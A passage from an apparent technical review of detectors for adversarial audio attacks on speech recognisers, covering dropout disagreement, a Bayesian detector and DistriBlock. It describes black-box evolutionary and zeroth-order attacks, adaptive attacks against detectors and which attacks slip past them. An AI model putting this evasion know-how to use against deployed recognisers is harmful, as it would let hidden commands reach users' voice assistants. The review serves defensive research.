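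The meaning of "entropy" in this comparison is also unclear. The paper describes the method only as entropy-based, while the slides describe it as a threshold on the entropy of the uncertainty distributions, which is Jayashankar and colleagues' term for the distances between passes. Taken literally, this is not the predictive entropy of the digit study. In the example with five transcripts, the attacked recording has shares of 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 at distances 0 to 3, which gives an entropy of 1.33 nats, compared with 0.50 for the benign recording. Distances of 0, 10, 10, 15 and 18 would also give 1.33, although those transcripts differ far more. Such a measure would be a weak baseline because it ignores the size of the disagreement.

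In the digit study, entropy did better than disagreement between token distributions. Those results don't cover disagreement between transcripts, and Jayashankar and colleagues provide some evidence that it can compete with entropy. A fair test would compare transcript disagreement with the entropy of the token distributions on the same recogniser, using the same kind of classifier. Since the two measures use different information, a detector might also combine them, as Jayashankar and colleagues suggest.

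### Ordinary mistakes cause disagreement too

Researchers had already used disagreement between dropout transcripts to find ordinary recognition errors. In 2019, Vyas, Dighe and colleagues used it to estimate word error rates on telephone conversations without a correct transcript (*Analyzing Uncertainties in Speech Recognition Using Dropout*). For their CTC recogniser, the estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with the true error rates. In one example, the dropout transcripts disagreed at the word the recogniser got wrong. The speaker said "agree with you" and the recogniser wrote "agree with the". Of four dropout passes, two wrote "you" and two wrote "the", while all four agreed on "a hundred percent there".

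*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Driven Self-Training* (2020) gives an idea of how many false alarms this could cause in an attack detector. Khurana, Moritz and colleagues, including Le Roux, trained a recogniser on newspaper sentences read aloud and applied it to TED talks, where it got 35% of the words wrong. To select reliable transcripts for further training, they ran three dropout passes per utterance and kept the utterance only if all three results were within a set edit distance of the transcript produced without dropout.

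With the limit at 30% of the transcript's length, only 38,000 of 100,000 utterances passed. An attack detector with that rule would have rejected the other 62%, all of them benign. Even with a limit of 70%, about a tenth failed. After one round of training on the selected talks, 66,000 passed the 30% limit, so much of the disagreement came from unfamiliar speech. The limits were not meant for detecting attacks, and the talks were much harder for this recogniser than its training data. Still, a classifier trained on five-second clips of read sentences could easily mistake a lecture or a conversation for an attack.

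It would also help the attack detector to divide edit distances by length, as Khurana and colleagues did. Its histogram uses raw edit counts, so a benign sentence of 100 characters will have distances about twice as large as one of 50 with the same rate of disagreement, and will look more suspicious.

### The cost of 50 passes

The detector runs the recogniser 50 times for each recording, plus once more if the final transcript comes from a pass without dropout. Finding the medoid takes 1,225 comparisons between transcripts, which require much less computation than the passes. The passes are independent, so a server can run them in parallel to keep the delay short, but it still performs about 50 times the computation of a single pass. A phone or smart speaker that recognises speech on the device may not have that capacity.

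Each pass also needs its own decoding, whereas a detector based on token distributions can stop before the search for the best text. Khurana and colleagues limited themselves to three passes because repeated beam search took too much computation. Three transcripts are enough for a yes-or-no rule but give a very rough estimate of four moments. Jayashankar and colleagues did not test how accuracy changes with fewer than 50 passes, so the minimum number their detector needs is unknown. When Pizarro and colleagues later built a detector for several large recognisers, they returned to the token distribution, which a single pass provides.

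## A Bayesian detector against attackers without access to the model

The digit and dropout studies computed their attacks using the recogniser's weights. An outsider attacking a commercial voice assistant usually doesn't have these and can only send in audio, look at the output and try again. *Mitigating Closed-model Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Modeling* (Yang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022), from Amazon's Alexa division, describes a detector built for this black-box setting. It uses a Bayesian layer with random weights and checks for unusual values inside the network, whereas the entropy detectors use only the output probabilities.

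### Searching without gradients

Yang, Ahmed and colleagues allowed the attacker 10,000 queries, presumably per recording, and tested two search methods.

The first attack is evolutionary and follows *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (Khare, Aralikatte and Mani, 2018). It works like the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues but needs only the transcript, not the probabilities. The attacker scores each of 100 noisy copies on how close its transcript is to the goal and how similar it sounds to the original. In each of up to 50 rounds, the attacker averages pairs of copies that do well on both scores, randomly changes about 0.5% of the samples and keeps the best 30 results.

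In the targeted attacks by Khare and colleagues, DeepSpeech's output was still one word away from the target on average. Listeners did no better than guessing at telling original from altered recordings, although 27% said they heard ticks in the background. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems* (2022), evolutionary attacks are strong but need many queries. Yang, Ahmed and colleagues therefore combined the two scores with a search procedure from image research that needs fewer queries.

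The second method, zeroth-order optimisation, estimates the gradient from queries. The attacker picks a random direction $u$ of length 1, moves the recording a small distance $\beta$ along it and measures how the loss $L$ changes:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(x + \beta u) - L(x)}{\beta}\, u$$

If the loss rises from 2.000 to 2.003 for a step of $\beta = 0.001$, the slope in this direction is 3. A transcript usually stays the same after such a small step, so this attacker probably needs output probabilities to get a loss that responds to it.

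Five seconds of audio contain 80,000 samples, so a random direction captures on average only 1/80,000 of the gradient's squared length. The attack therefore searches in a compressed representation of the audio, which Yang, Ahmed and colleagues computed with wav2vec 2.0, a network pre-trained on raw speech. One of the recognisers under attack was also built on wav2vec 2.0, so the attacker may have known more about it than a black-box attacker would.

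A gradient shows an attacker how to change every sample at once. Without one, the attacker starts from random noise and keeps changes that happen to help, so much of the final noise serves no purpose. This fits the segmental SNRs reported by Pizarro and colleagues, where the genetic attack's noise was louder than the Carlini-Wagner attack's on all seven recognisers.

An attacker who sees only text also has no incentive to make the recogniser more confident once the text is right, so an uncertainty detector would catch the attack more easily.

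The part of the noise that contributes to the attack is very effective. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, the two attacks raised the word error rates of Amazon's recognisers by 23 percentage points on average, while plain Gaussian noise raised them by about 0.4 points.

### From hidden values to a distance

The detector adapts BATER, a method for images from *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021). BATER runs an image through a Bayesian classifier several times and collects the outputs of selected hidden layers. It then compares them with the outputs for benign training images of the predicted class. If an attacker has altered an image of a car so that the classifier labels it an aeroplane, its hidden-layer outputs may still differ from those for real aeroplanes.

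The speech version works as follows:

1. The recording passes through a network with an additional variational layer, in which every weight has a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation.
2. A sampling method called Flipout draws nearly independent weights for each recording.
3. The hidden values from these draws form a latent distribution, which describes the network's internal response to the recording.
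4. The detector computes the 1-Wasserstein distance between distributions of hidden values.
5. The system filters out recordings that the detector considers adversarial.

For two sets of $n$ values, sorted from lowest to highest, the distance is

$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i - b_i|.$$

Suppose benign speech gives the values −1, 0, 0 and 1. A new benign recording with the values −1, 0, 0 and 1.2 has a Wasserstein distance of 0.05 from them. An attacked recording with the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 has a distance of (2 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.5, although its mean is also zero. The Wasserstein distance depends on how far the values have moved, while KL divergence becomes infinite when one distribution has values where the other has none.

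The wider spread in this example matches Li and colleagues' finding that PGD increased the standard deviation of the hidden values for images. Yang, Ahmed and colleagues plotted the same quantity for speech and concluded that it identifies attacked recordings accurately.

They don't explain which recordings they use for comparison. BATER compares an image with others of the same predicted class, but a transcript is a sequence of words and has no single class. They also don't describe the rule that turns the distance into a decision. BATER uses logistic regression, which weights the distances from several layers and outputs a probability that the image is adversarial.

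### The argument for random weights

Yang, Ahmed and colleagues support the design with an inequality from the BATER paper. Let $f(x,w)$ be the network's output for recording $x$ and weights $w$, which vary symmetrically around their mean $w_0$. If the gradient of $f$ with respect to the recording is roughly linear in the weights, then

$$W\big(f(x+\delta, w),\, f(x, w)\big) \;\geq\; W\big(f(x+\delta, w_0),\, f(x, w_0)\big).$$

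Random weights separate attacked from original outputs at least as well as fixed weights do. For a single recording and a small perturbation, this holds because the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the difference between their means. Under the linearity assumption, that difference equals the difference between the outputs at the mean weights.

The inequality does not depend on $\delta$ being adversarial, so it applies equally to harmless background noise of the same size. Random weights could therefore push noisy benign recordings away from clean ones as well. The detector also never has the original version of an attacked recording, so it has to compare the recording with other speech, which varies for many reasons unrelated to attacks. Experiments are needed to show whether the gap between attacked and benign speech grows faster than the variation within benign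 speech.

Li and colleagues tested BATER against PGD on images and found that it worked better with a Bayesian network, whose weights are random, than with an ordinary one. On small colour photographs, the AUROC for the ten classes ranged from 0.915 to 0.995 with the Bayesian network and from 0.410 to 0.729 with the ordinary one. The later journal version, *Adversarial Examples Detection With Bayesian Neural Network* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2024), found that four passes were enough for good results on handwritten digits. If four passes are also enough for speech, the method would need far less computation than the dropout detector, which uses 50.

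### A separate detector or part of the recogniser

A developer could put such a network in front of the recogniser to reject recordings before transcription, and several recognisers could share it. But a perturbation optimised against one recogniser may hardly disturb a different network, which would then fail to detect it. A detector that measures the recogniser's own uncertainty avoids this problem because it examines the model under attack.

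Yang, Ahmed and colleagues call their detector an additional component but describe its Bayesian part as a layer that developers can integrate into a recogniser, so the design seems to lie between a separate component and a part of the recogniser. Unlike comparing token distributions from several draws, the method doesn't need the draws to refer to the same position in the text, because it can pool hidden values from the whole recording. However, pooling discards the timing, so an attack on one word in a long recording may barely change the pooled distribution.

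Yang, Ahmed and colleagues argue that detection suits products whose recognisers change often, because adversarial training would have to be repeated after each update. A detector that uses the recogniser's hidden values would probably need recalibration after each update too, though this should take much less work than retraining the recogniser.

If the random layer also affects the transcript, it could make the attacker's search harder. In the example above, the loss changed by 0.003, and the true slope was 3. If the loss also varied by 0.01 between identical queries, the estimated slope could be off by 10 or more. The attacker would then have to average many queries and would soon run out of them. Yang, Ahmed and colleagues did not test this separately.

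### Detecting untargeted attacks

The tests used LibriSpeech, with 960 hours for training and 2,000 random recordings from its clean development set for the attacks. There were three recognisers:

- an RNN Transducer, which combines an audio encoder with a second network that reads the tokens output so far
- a Conformer, which combines attention with convolution, an operation that picks up local patterns
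- a recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0

The main baseline was the temporal dependency detector from *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018). It transcribes the first part of a recording on its own and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. The two are usually much more consistent for benign recordings than for attacked ones. In one of the paper's examples, an attacked recording came out as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but its first half alone came out as "he goes cancer".

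For the untargeted test, Yang, Ahmed and colleagues mixed 2,000 recordings with Gaussian noise, 2,000 with evolutionary noise and 2,000 with zeroth-order noise. The table shows the reduction in word error rate in percentage points.

| Recogniser | Detector | AUROC | False positives | False negatives | Reduction in word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN Transducer | Temporal dependency | 0.823 | 12.2% | 6.4% | 8.4 |
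| RNN Transducer | Bayesian | 0.901 | 6.2% | 2.3% | 13.4 |
| Conformer | Temporal dependency | 0.834 | 10.3% | 7.1% | 9.6 |
| Conformer | Bayesian | 0.923 | 5.2% | 2.3% | 15.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Temporal dependency | 0.801 | 14.3% | 8.2% | 7.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Bayesian | 0.911 | 5.8% | 3.2% | 14.9 |

The Bayesian detector is better than the temporal dependency baseline on every measure. It reduces the word error rate by 5.02 to 7.47 percentage points more than the baseline does, a difference given in the abstract as a reduction of 5.02 to 7.47%. In relative terms, its reduction was 57% to 100% larger than the baseline's.

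These reductions come from rejecting recordings, so they do not mean that the system recovered the speaker's words. Rejecting difficult benign recordings would also lower the error rate, but their speakers would get no transcript.

Even a false positive rate of 5 to 6% would be too high for a product, and the true rate may be higher, because the reported figures are inconsistent. With the RNN Transducer, the detector reportedly caught 97.7% of attacks at a false positive rate of 6.2%. That implies an AUROC of at least 0.977 × 0.938 = 0.916, but the reported value is 0.901. For the other two recognisers, the reported AUROC is also below the implied minimum, but by 0.002 or less.

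The numbers would be compatible if the percentages were shares of all 6,000 recordings. The paper does not make explicit whether the 2,000 recordings with Gaussian noise were the benign ones. In that case, if they were, the detector would have rejected almost 19% of them when the RNN Transducer was used. Using noisy recordings as the benign class would at least make the test harder than using only clean speech.

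Temporal dependency did worse here than in the original study, where its AUROC on LibriSpeech was 0.93 against the Carlini-Wagner attack. That attack makes the model transcribe the recording as a completely different sentence, and this sentence tends to become garbled when the detector cuts the audio. An untargeted attack only has to cause mistakes, and the same mistakes may appear in the transcripts of both the cut and the full audio.

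### Stopping a chosen command

In the targeted test, the attacker wanted the recogniser to output "open the door". The table gives the share of attacks that failed, averaged over the three recognisers.

| Defence | Evolutionary attack | Zeroth-order attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 24.6% |
| Smoothing the waveform | 10.5% | 24.7% |
| Reducing the sampling rate to 8 kHz | 9.8% | 24.6% |
| Temporal dependency | 86.5% | 90.8% |
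| Speech enhancement with a neural network | 81.3% | 91.4% |
| Bayesian detector | 91.9% | 94.1% |

The improvement in "detection rate" reported in the abstract comes from this table, but the rate counts all failed attacks, including those that would have failed without a defence. The Bayesian detector leads the best baseline by 5.42 percentage points (6.26% in relative terms) against the evolutionary attack and by 2.77 points (3.03%) against the zeroth-order attack. The benefit is clearer in the share of attacks that still succeed, which falls from 13.5% with the best baseline to 8.1% for the evolutionary attack and from 8.6% to 5.9% for the zeroth-order attack. These are relative reductions of 40% and 32%.

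Smoothing and a lower sampling rate barely helped, although Yang, Li and colleagues had found them very effective against the genetic attack on single command words. In their experiment, lowering the sampling rate cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 3.2%, but the noise was at most 5 units on what appears to be the usual 16-bit scale. Amazon's limit of 0.01 is about 65 times larger if the audio samples lie between −1 and 1, and louder noise probably survives such processing more easily.

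### Attacked training examples and access to the detector

Yang, Ahmed and colleagues do not report whether their detector needs attacked recordings for training. BATER needs attacked examples to fit the logistic regression and to select the hidden layers. On colour photographs, PGD had its clearest effects in the later layers and the Carlini-Wagner attack in the earlier ones, so training on the wrong attack could result in selecting the wrong layers. Li, Tang and colleagues found that BATER still worked when they trained it on one attack and tested it on another. A Gaussian detector fitted to benign distances would not need attacked examples, but neither group reports trying one.

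Anyone reproducing the Amazon results would have to settle this point and choose the number of passes and the decision threshold, neither of which the paper gives.

Yang, Ahmed and colleagues describe their attacks as adaptive, with noise "jointly optimized" against the recogniser and the detector, but the only untargeted objective they give maximises the recogniser's error and contains no term for the detector. They don't specify whether the attacker saw the detector's distance, only its decision to accept or reject, or neither. They also give no results for non-adaptive noise, so readers can't tell how much the attacker gained from knowing about the detector.

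Access to the detector could help an attacker a great deal. An attacker using an evolutionary algorithm who learns only whether the system rejected a recording can discard rejected copies and continue with the rest, though this takes extra queries. An attacker with full access can do more. In 2021, Li and colleagues considered it difficult to compute gradients through BATER's distance and used an indirect attack instead, against which BATER had an AUROC of 0.945 on handwritten digits and 0.893 on colour photographs. By 2024 they had found a way to approximate these gradients, and the resulting attack lowered the AUROC to 0.644 and 0.801 respectively.

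## Detection from a single forward pass on seven recognisers

DistriBlock, which Pizarro and colleagues presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2024, needs only one network and one pass. It checks whether the token distributions that a recogniser already computes look unusual. By comparison, the dropout detector of Jayashankar and colleagues runs the recogniser 50 times per recording, and the ensemble in the digit study uses five networks.

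The digit study gave some reason to expect this to work, because a plain feed-forward network's entropy detected attacks about as well as the sampled networks' entropy. Pizarro and colleagues tested the idea on full vocabularies, in four languages and against five attacks. In most of their tests, the attacker ignored the detector. An attack optimised against the detector can evade it, but the noise it adds is then much louder.

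### Six measurements per time step

At each time step, DistriBlock computes the entropy of the token distribution and its largest, smallest and median probability. A low largest probability means that the recogniser's prediction is uncertain. The median and smallest probabilities belong to tokens with almost no chance of being chosen. In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, the median probability may be one in a million.

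The other two measurements compare each distribution with the next one in the recording. One is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p^{(t)} \,\|\, p^{(t+1)}) = \sum_{i} p^{(t)}(i) \ln \frac{p^{(t)}(i)}{p^{(t+1)}(i)},$$

and the other is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average $M$:

$$D_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p^{(t)} \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p^{(t+1)} \,\|\, M)$$

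Unlike the KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats.

A recording has many time steps, so DistriBlock reduces each measurement's values to their mean, median, maximum or minimum. Applying these four summaries to six measurements gives 24 scores. The "mean median", for example, is the median probability at each step, averaged over all steps.

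### Divergence across time is a different quantity

The KL formula looks like the averaged KL divergence of the digit study, but it compares distributions from one network at two successive moments, whereas the digit study compared distributions from different draws for the same moment of audio. Disagreement between draws indicates that the weights are poorly determined, while a change between moments may only mean that the speaker has moved on to another sound.

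Two cases with three output units show the difference. Each assumes that a second draw would give exactly the same output as the first.

| Two successive time steps | KL across time | Jensen-Shannon across time | KL across draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), then (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 4.447 | 0.630 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), then (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0 |

The first row is a clearly spoken "a" followed by a clearly spoken "b", and its divergence across time is large. In the second row, the recogniser splits its probability between the two letters throughout, and the divergence is close to zero. A high divergence therefore does not necessarily indicate uncertainty.

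Pizarro and colleagues included these measurements for a different reason. Successive frames of audio overlap, so a recogniser often predicts the same token several times in a row, and they expected the noise of an attack to make the output change more from one frame to the next. This argument suits CTC recognisers, but five of the seven recognisers used a decoder with attention. Such a decoder produces a new token at each step, and successive tokens usually differ in benign speech too.

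### The recognisers and the recordings

The seven systems cover three architectures. Two combine a wav2vec 2.0 encoder with CTC, three use an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) as the decoder, and two are transformers. The table shows word error rates on 100 benign clips before and after Pizarro and colleagues added background noise and room echo.

| Recogniser | Output units | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, noisy |
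|---|---|---|---|
| Italian LSTM | 500 | 15.7% | 31.7% |
| English LSTM | 1,000 | 5.4% | 8.5% |
| English LSTM with language model | 5,000 | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Mandarin wav2vec | 21,128 | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| German wav2vec | 32 | 8.7% | 16.1% |
| Mandarin transformer | 5,000 | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| English transformer with language model | 5,000 | 3.1% | 11.9% |

The English clips come from audiobooks and the Mandarin ones from Aishell, a corpus of read speech. The Italian and German clips come from CommonVoice, where some background noise is normal. Pizarro and colleagues drew 200 clips of at most five seconds from each test set, because computing an attack on a longer clip can take up to an hour. They used 100 clips for testing and the other 100 for choosing scores and thresholds.

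Each targeted attack had to produce a different sentence from the same corpus, with as many tokens as the original, so the attacker always replaced the whole sentence. Averaging over time suits such attacks, and the experiments do not show how well it would catch a single altered word in a long recording. Pizarro and colleagues also grouped the clips by length, from two words to more than ten, and the AUROC was at least 0.986 in all groups but one. These results do not show how well the method catches small changes either, because the attacks on short clips also replaced everything that was said.

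Three kinds of detector use the scores. The simplest is a Gaussian detector on a single score. The second takes a majority vote among the three, five, seven or nine Gaussian detectors that did best on the validation clips. The third is a neural network with three layers of 72 neurons, trained on 80 benign clips and 80 Carlini-Wagner attacks.

A Gaussian detector does not need attacked recordings, but these experiments used Carlini-Wagner attacks to help rank the scores and set the threshold. The published accuracies therefore depend on knowing at least one attack in advance.

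### Noise flooding and temporal dependency

Pizarro and colleagues compared DistriBlock with two older detectors that use only the recogniser's final output. One of them, noise flooding, comes from *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (Rajaratnam and Kalita, 2018). It adds weak random noise to the recording and makes the noise louder until the recogniser's output changes. If little noise is enough, it flags the recording, because adversarial perturbations are more easily disrupted by random noise than benign speech is.

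Rajaratnam and Kalita tested the method on a model that recognises ten command words, against the genetic attack. They also restricted the noise to particular frequency bands and combined five such versions with a classifier based on decision trees. This combination detected 93.5% of the attacks, and 91.8% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. The test had 856 attacked and 900 benign recordings, so the combination must have flagged about 71 benign ones, or 8%.

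The other baseline is the temporal dependency detector of Yang, Li and colleagues, which the Amazon study also used. It computes the word error rate between the transcript of a recording's first part and the beginning of the full transcript. Abdullah and colleagues describe a version that uses the first half. The check takes about one and a half forward passes, but the recording can't be too short, since half of a two-word command leaves little to compare.

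DistriBlock is faster than either. On a data-centre graphics card, transcribing 100 clips took 39.7 seconds on average over the seven recognisers, and 41.6 seconds with the neural-network detector switched on. The detector added about 20 milliseconds per clip, or 5%, ranging from 4 milliseconds on the Italian LSTM to 32 on the English transformer. Noise flooding has to run the recogniser again at every noise level.

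### Entropy and the median lead the ranking

The next table gives average AUROCs over the seven recognisers for telling benign clips from Carlini-Wagner attacks, with a Gaussian detector on each score.

| Measurement per time step | Combined over time by | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability | mean | 0.987 |
| Entropy | mean | 0.987 |
| Entropy | maximum | 0.981 |
| Largest probability | mean | 0.962 |
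| Smallest probability | mean | 0.954 |
| KL divergence to the next step | mean | 0.916 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence to the next step | mean | 0.672 |

The mean median and the mean entropy perform equally well. Pizarro and colleagues chose the mean median for their main results, but in their separate tables for each recogniser, the mean entropy has the higher average AUROC, at 0.988 compared with 0.986. With 100 clips of each kind, the standard error of a single AUROC near 0.99 is about 0.008, so these differences are too small to be meaningful.

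Maximum entropy, the score used in the digit study, performs only slightly worse than mean entropy on clean speech, but the gap widens when noisy clips replace the clean benign ones. Average detection performance then falls from 0.988 to 0.967 with mean entropy and from 0.978 to 0.933 with maximum entropy, which drops to 0.812 on the Italian recogniser. A single uncertain time step is enough to raise the maximum, so the mean is the better choice for full sentences recorded outside a studio.

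The success of the median surprised Pizarro and colleagues, and they leave it unexplained. The puzzle is that the median does not respond to the kind of uncertainty one would expect from an attack. Suppose a recogniser has five output units:

| Time step | Probabilities | Entropy | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner | (0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.223 | 0.010 |
| Close race between two tokens | (0.50, 0.49, 0.004, 0.003, 0.003) | 0.753 | 0.004 |

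If an attack stopped as soon as the attacker's token became more probable than the true one, many steps would look like the second row, and entropy would rise but the median would fall.

The output layer offers a possible explanation. It computes a raw value $z_i$ for every token and converts these values into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. When one token is far ahead, its term makes up nearly the whole sum, and the logarithm of the median probability is approximately

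$$\ln p_{\text{median}} \approx z_{\text{median}} - z_{\text{max}}.$$

The median therefore measures how far the most likely token is ahead of an ordinary, irrelevant one. An attack may shrink this lead because the altered audio is a poorer match than real speech for clean examples of the target sounds. Many tokens that appear in neither text would then become slightly more likely. This is speculation, and the AUROCs cannot confirm it, because a Gaussian detector flags unusually low values as well as high ones. A plot of the token probabilities before and after an attack would show whether this happens.

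### Some scores work on one recogniser and fail on another

The averages hide large differences between recognisers. The table compares mean entropy with two less reliable scores, again on clean speech and Carlini-Wagner attacks.

| Recogniser | Mean entropy | Mean of the smallest probability | Median KL to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian LSTM | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.403 |
| English LSTM | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.259 |
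| English LSTM with language model | 0.990 | 0.731 | 0.987 |
| Mandarin wav2vec | 0.985 | 0.862 | 0.869 |
| German wav2vec | 0.978 | 0.992 | 0.583 |
| Mandarin transformer | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.969 |
| English transformer with language model | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.909 |

The median KL divergence scores 0.259, far below chance, on the plain English LSTM and 0.987 on the one with a language model. The smallest probability does better on the plain LSTM, with 0.990 against 0.731.

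The language model could explain the difference, but the two systems also have different vocabulary sizes, 1,000 and 5,000 units. The pattern also doesn't hold elsewhere, since the median KL divergence does well on the Mandarin transformer too, which has no language model. The distinction between CTC and attention does not explain the results either. The mean Jensen-Shannon divergence should work best on the two CTC systems, but it scores 0.81 and 0.59 on them and 0.98 on the English LSTM with a language model.

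Mean entropy never falls below 0.978. It is therefore a good first choice for a developer who wants to protect a new recogniser but has no attacked recordings to test with. A 2026 follow-up by Pizarro and colleagues, which includes Whisper among its recognisers, uses mean entropy for the same reason.

### Detection across the five attacks

The table below compares two detectors, the Gaussian detector on the mean median and the neural network, with the two older methods. Values are AUROCs averaged over the seven recognisers.

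| Attack | Benign speech | Noise flooding | Temporal dependency | Mean median | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | clean | 0.896 | 0.953 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Carlini-Wagner | noisy | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.970 | 0.952 |
| Psychoacoustic | clean | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Kenansville | clean | 0.816 | 0.783 | 0.898 | 0.919 |
| PGD | clean | 0.796 | 0.743 | 0.866 | 0.796 |
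| Genetic | clean | 0.594 | 0.550 | 0.597 | 0.694 |

Both targeted attacks are easy to detect. Hiding the noise from human listeners does not affect detection, and the neural network detects psychoacoustic attacks although it was trained only on Carlini-Wagner examples. This is modest generalisation, because the psychoacoustic attack starts from a finished Carlini-Wagner example and produces the same text.

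The older methods can detect some targeted attacks well. On the Mandarin wav2vec system, temporal dependency has an AUROC of 0.994, slightly above the 0.990 of the mean median. Temporal dependency also requires only transcripts, whereas DistriBlock needs the recogniser's internal probabilities.

Untargeted attacks are harder to detect, and the results depend more on the recogniser. For PGD, the mean median has an AUROC of 0.998 on the English LSTM with a language model and 0.750 on the English transformer. The transformer's word error rate was over 100% under PGD and 41% under Kenansville, yet Kenansville was easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.894. An attack that causes more errors therefore does not always cause more uncertainty. PGD may have led the transformer to make confident mistakes, whereas Kenansville removes parts of the signal, which probably made the transformer's output more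 uncertain.

The Kenansville result also applies only to the strongest of the three settings that Pizarro and colleagues tried. At the weakest setting, the attack barely changes the transcript and would presumably be harder to detect.

Pizarro and colleagues consider untargeted attacks less threatening, partly because people can easily hear the noise. Their measurements only partly support the claim about audibility. On the plain English LSTM, the segmental SNR was 15.1 decibels for the untargeted PGD attack and 14.9 for the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, so PGD was no louder by this measure, but it was about 7 decibels louder by peak amplitude.

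### The genetic attack behaves like background noise

No detector works well against the genetic attack. The mean median averages an AUROC of 0.597, with values below 0.5 on two recognisers. Pizarro and colleagues suggest that the attack escapes detection because it changes so little of the text. Between 4% and 23% of the attacked clips were still transcribed without error. These clips count as missed attacks even though the attack failed.

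The differences between recognisers fit this explanation fairly well. The attack did the least damage to the English transformer, which got 18% of the words wrong and had the lowest AUROC, 0.456. It did the most damage to the Mandarin transformer, which got 44% wrong and had the highest AUROC, 0.694. The Italian LSTM is an exception, with 42% of the words wrong but an AUROC of only 0.579.

When the attack leaves most words unchanged, most time steps may look normal, and the mean over time hardly changes. More computation does not make the attack much stronger. Increasing the number of rounds from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the word error rate by at most about three percentage points.

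Noise flooding's performance depends heavily on the task. On single command words, it caught over 90% of genetic attacks, though Rajaratnam and Kalita trained it on examples of that attack. They also removed the 128 of 1,800 attacks that failed, so every remaining attack had changed the model's only output. On full sentences, it does no better than the mean median.

The genetic attack also resembles ordinary noise. Its segmental SNR was between 1.7 and 8.8 decibels, compared with −3.7 to 5.3 for background noise in the noisy benign clips. The English transformer got 12% of words wrong with background noise alone and 18% under the attack. A detector that accepts people speaking in a noisy room will have difficulty rejecting recordings with similar noise levels and mistakes. On the Mandarin transformer, however, the attack caused six times as many errors as background noise did, and the neural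 network, which combines all the measurements, reached an AUROC of 0.840.

The genetic attacks that DistriBlock misses are a limited danger as long as the attacker only wants to cause mistakes and causes few of them. A genetic attack that forced the recogniser to produce a chosen sentence, as the original attack did with single command words, would have to change more of the output, so DistriBlock might detect it more easily.

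### What the threshold was set to do

Pizarro and colleagues set each detector's threshold on validation clips of benign speech and Carlini-Wagner attacks, aiming for at most 1% false positives and at least 50% true positives, and kept that threshold for all other tests. In distinguishing the two targeted attacks from clean and noisy benign speech, the mean-median detector was correct in 91.6% of cases, compared with 86.7% for temporal dependency and 85.0% for noise flooding. Its reported false positive rate was 1%. On the untargeted attacks, its accuracy fell to 69.5% and its reported false positive rate rose to 49%.

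A "positive" in these tables must be a benign recording that the detector accepted, so the false positive rate is the share of attacks that it let through. A rate of 0.49 therefore means that the detector missed about half of the attacks, not that it rejected half of all benign speech. The counts for the Italian recogniser support this reading. There are 96 "true positives" for clean speech whether the attack is Carlini-Wagner or PGD, and 77 when noisy speech replaces the clean clips. The reported rate also changed with the attack, whereas a false positive rate in the usual sense depends only on the benign clips and the threshold, which stayed the same.

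Adding up the counts for all seven recognisers gives the error rates in the usual terms.

| Recordings | Error | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, clean | wrongly flagged | 12% |
| Benign, noisy | wrongly flagged | 20% |
| Carlini-Wagner | missed | 0.6% |
| Psychoacoustic | missed | 0.7% |
| Kenansville | missed | 28% |
| PGD | missed | 43% |
| Genetic | missed | 77% |

The threshold kept missed attacks near 1%, but the detector also rejected benign speech, on average about one clean clip in eight and one noisy clip in five. Background noise lowered AUROC only from 0.989 to 0.970, but at this threshold it nearly doubled the false alarms. On the Italian recogniser, they rose from 4 to 23 per 100 clips.

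The older detectors performed worse on clean benign speech. Noise flooding rejected 26% of the clips, and temporal dependency rejected 21%. On noisy speech, noise flooding rejected 31% of benign clips, although its AUROC improved.

Setting the threshold on one attack also explains some odd results for others. The threshold is the most permissive one that misses at most 1% of Carlini-Wagner attacks. On the English transformer, the Carlini-Wagner scores lie far from the benign ones, so the threshold was also far from the benign scores. The detector flagged none of the 100 clean clips but missed all 100 PGD attacks, although the AUROC of 0.750 shows that many of them had unusual scores. On the English LSTM with a language model, the Carlini-Wagner and benign scores overlap, so the threshold fell among the benign scores. That detector caught every PGD attack but flagged 33 of the 100 clean clips.

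A defender could avoid this dependence by setting the threshold from benign clips alone, for example so that the detector flags the most unusual 1% of them. The published counts cover only one threshold per recogniser, so they do not show how many attacks such a detector would catch.

Voting helped mainly where the mean median was weak. On the English LSTM with a language model, a vote among seven scores raised detection accuracy on targeted attacks from 81.3% to 95.0%. On average across the recognisers, voting made detection of targeted attacks slightly worse and raised accuracy on untargeted attacks from 69.5% to at most 73.5%. Most of the chosen scores are based on entropy or the median, so they probably tend to make the same mistakes.

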